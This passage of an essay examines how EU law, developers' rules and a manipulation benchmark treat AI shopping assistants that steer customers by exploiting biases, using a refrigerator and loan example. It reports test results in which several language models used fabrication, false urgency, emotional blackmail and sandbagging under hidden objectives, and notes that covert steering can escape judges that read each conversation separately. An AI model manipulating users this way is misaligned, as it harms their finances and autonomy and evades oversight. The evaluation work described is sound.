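A Digital Fairness Act could go further. The European Commission consulted the public on such a law in 2025, asking about dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. A rule against setting prices by a customer's estimated biases would cover a loan priced this way without anyone having to prove significant harm or show that a consumer was misled. But the rule would be hard to enforce unless authorities could inspect how lenders set their prices.

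In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein defends something broader, a right not to be manipulated. He is wary of making it a single legal right, because the concept is vague and a general ban could forbid too much, so he would start by prohibiting particular practices. He compares the worst of them to theft, since the manipulator takes people's money without their real agreement. The loan is a plausible candidate for prohibition, but silent ordering that leaves the user $157 better off isn't, even if it wrongs the user in a Kantian sense.

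### Who enforces the rules

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and that the amendment did not delay the existing prohibitions.

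The amendment also changed who supervises assistants. The EU's AI Office generally has sole responsibility when the same company or corporate group develops both the assistant and the model it runs on, which would cover ChatGPT. A shop that builds its own assistant on another company's model answers to a national authority, and Cooley notes that national authorities also remain responsible for financial institutions. If ChatGPT recommended a refrigerator, the shop's assistant sold it and a bank provided the loan, the user might have to complain to three regulators about the purchase.

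Enforcement has hardly begun. The ban on manipulation became enforceable on 2 August 2025, but about a year after it first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced action under any of the Article 5 prohibitions. The AI Office gained its own enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people and that the Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI. The Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes a case as the first test of the rules, but that case concerns incidents at AI companies, so it may have little bearing on steering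 customers.

### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closest to the philosophers' objection. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, with no exception for good ends. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, the constitution treats that as a warning sign.

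A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude does, but can't have it psychologically manipulate users against their own interests. The general rule against manipulation also forbids manipulating users for their own good, which the first restriction alone would not rule out.

The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it. This is much closer to Danaher's accountant than to an assistant that insists on teaching.

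The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. They also say OpenAI won't allow its models to be used for manipulation at scale or to undermine human autonomy, and they discourage emotional reliance on the assistant. Whether the rule on steering prohibits a nudge depends largely on whose agenda the nudge serves. If a user had earlier asked for help lowering their bills, an assistant that listed the efficient refrigerator first without explaining why could be serving the user's agenda. If it did so to promote energy conservation, the agenda would be its own, but a user who saw only the list couldn't tell the difference.

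Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for extra precautions when a model reaches a critical capability level. At that level, someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. This is a sensible way to decide how closely to guard a model, but it offers no guidance on everyday choices such as buying a refrigerator, where a model far below the threshold can still exploit a user's present bias.

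### The five acts under these rules

No court has ruled on a case like the refrigerator, so the entries on European law are predictions.

| | AI Act, Article 5 | EU consumer law | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Name the suspected bias | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the aim is to inform and not to shame |
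| Teach the comparison | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Put the efficient model first, silently, for the user's benefit | Allowed, since significant harm is unlikely | Left open | Left open, depending on whose agenda it serves | Forbidden if the order exploits the user's bias |
| Use the bias to sell the instalment plan | Probably allowed, unless the user is over-indebted and the harm is significant | Forbidden if it misleads, otherwise left open | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

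None of these rules prevents an assistant from giving users reasons. They differ on whether it may covertly steer users with good intentions, and the split is roughly the same as the one among philosophers. The AI Act allows this on welfarist grounds, while Anthropic forbids it for reasons similar to Hausman and Welch's.

Anthropic's rule also has a gap. If Claude learned in training to list efficient appliances first for everyone, it wouldn't obviously be exploiting anyone's bias, but many users would still buy whatever came first. That tendency may change what people buy as much as deliberate steering would.

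Developers' rules also differ from law. A company can change them whenever it likes, and a user who thinks an assistant has broken them can complain but generally can't demand a remedy. By Schmidt's standard, even a strict rule leaves users subject to the company's power if they can't enforce it.

### Testing whether assistants comply

A written rule also doesn't guarantee how a model behaves, so somebody has to test the model. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 invented scenarios, 200 of them about consumer advice. In each scenario, GPT-4o played a person with a personality and some psychological weaknesses, and the model being tested advised that person. The model also had an instruction about its main objective, hidden from the simulated person. After four turns, GPT-4o read the model's written reasoning and replies, and scored the conversation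 from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail.

Four models averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. More capable models tended to score higher, but this doesn't seem inevitable, since GPT-5.4 scored below all four despite ranking above three of them in general ability. Consumer advice was one of the three highest-scoring kinds of scenario, averaging more than 26.5 points.

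Yue and colleagues then changed the hidden instructions for two of the models. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy cut its score for emotional blackmail by about 1 point and its score for encouraging dependence by 1.4. Telling it to pursue an outcome, such as a particular choice or a longer conversation, raised those scores by 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated person resisted. The test is useful because a shop that builds on a model writes such instructions, and the developer's rules have to hold when the shop's instructions conflict with them.

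The total scores are harder to interpret. They correlate at about −0.89 with a measure of how well the simulated person kept to an independent judgement. This may partly reflect GPT-4o's consistency with itself rather than successful manipulation, because GPT-4o played the person and also judged both the manipulation and the resistance. One of the most common strategies, "strategic sandbagging", was associated with better resistance. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective also raised its scores for sandbagging and obfuscation, which Yue and colleagues think may reflect cautious wording, in which case an assistant can raise its manipulation score by hedging.

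The test has bigger gaps for an assistant that models users' biases. Its conversations last four turns, not months. GPT-4o can play an impatient shopper, but it has no bills to pay, so it can't show how much present bias would cost a real person. The consumer scenarios cover selective information and slanted comparisons, but the judge reads each conversation separately. If an assistant silently puts one refrigerator first for users who dislike large bills, every transcript will contain a short, accurate and sensible list. Detecting the steering requires comparing the lists that different users received.

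A test of compliance also has to fit the rule. Anthropic forbids exploiting biases at all, so a tester needs to check whether an assistant's wording, offers or the order of its options change with a user's apparent weaknesses. Comparing its responses to two accounts that differ in one sentence could reveal such changes. The AI Act's ban depends on significant harm, and transcripts don't show what happened to the user's finances afterwards. Researchers would have to follow real customers for months to measure that.

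Assistants could lawfully be tested on real customers. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product goes on sale, but the European Commission says that this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a trial with real customers must comply with the ban on manipulation. Using cheap products and offering refunds would keep any harm well below the "significant harm" that the ban requires. The ban is therefore a poor reason to test assistants only on simulated shoppers.
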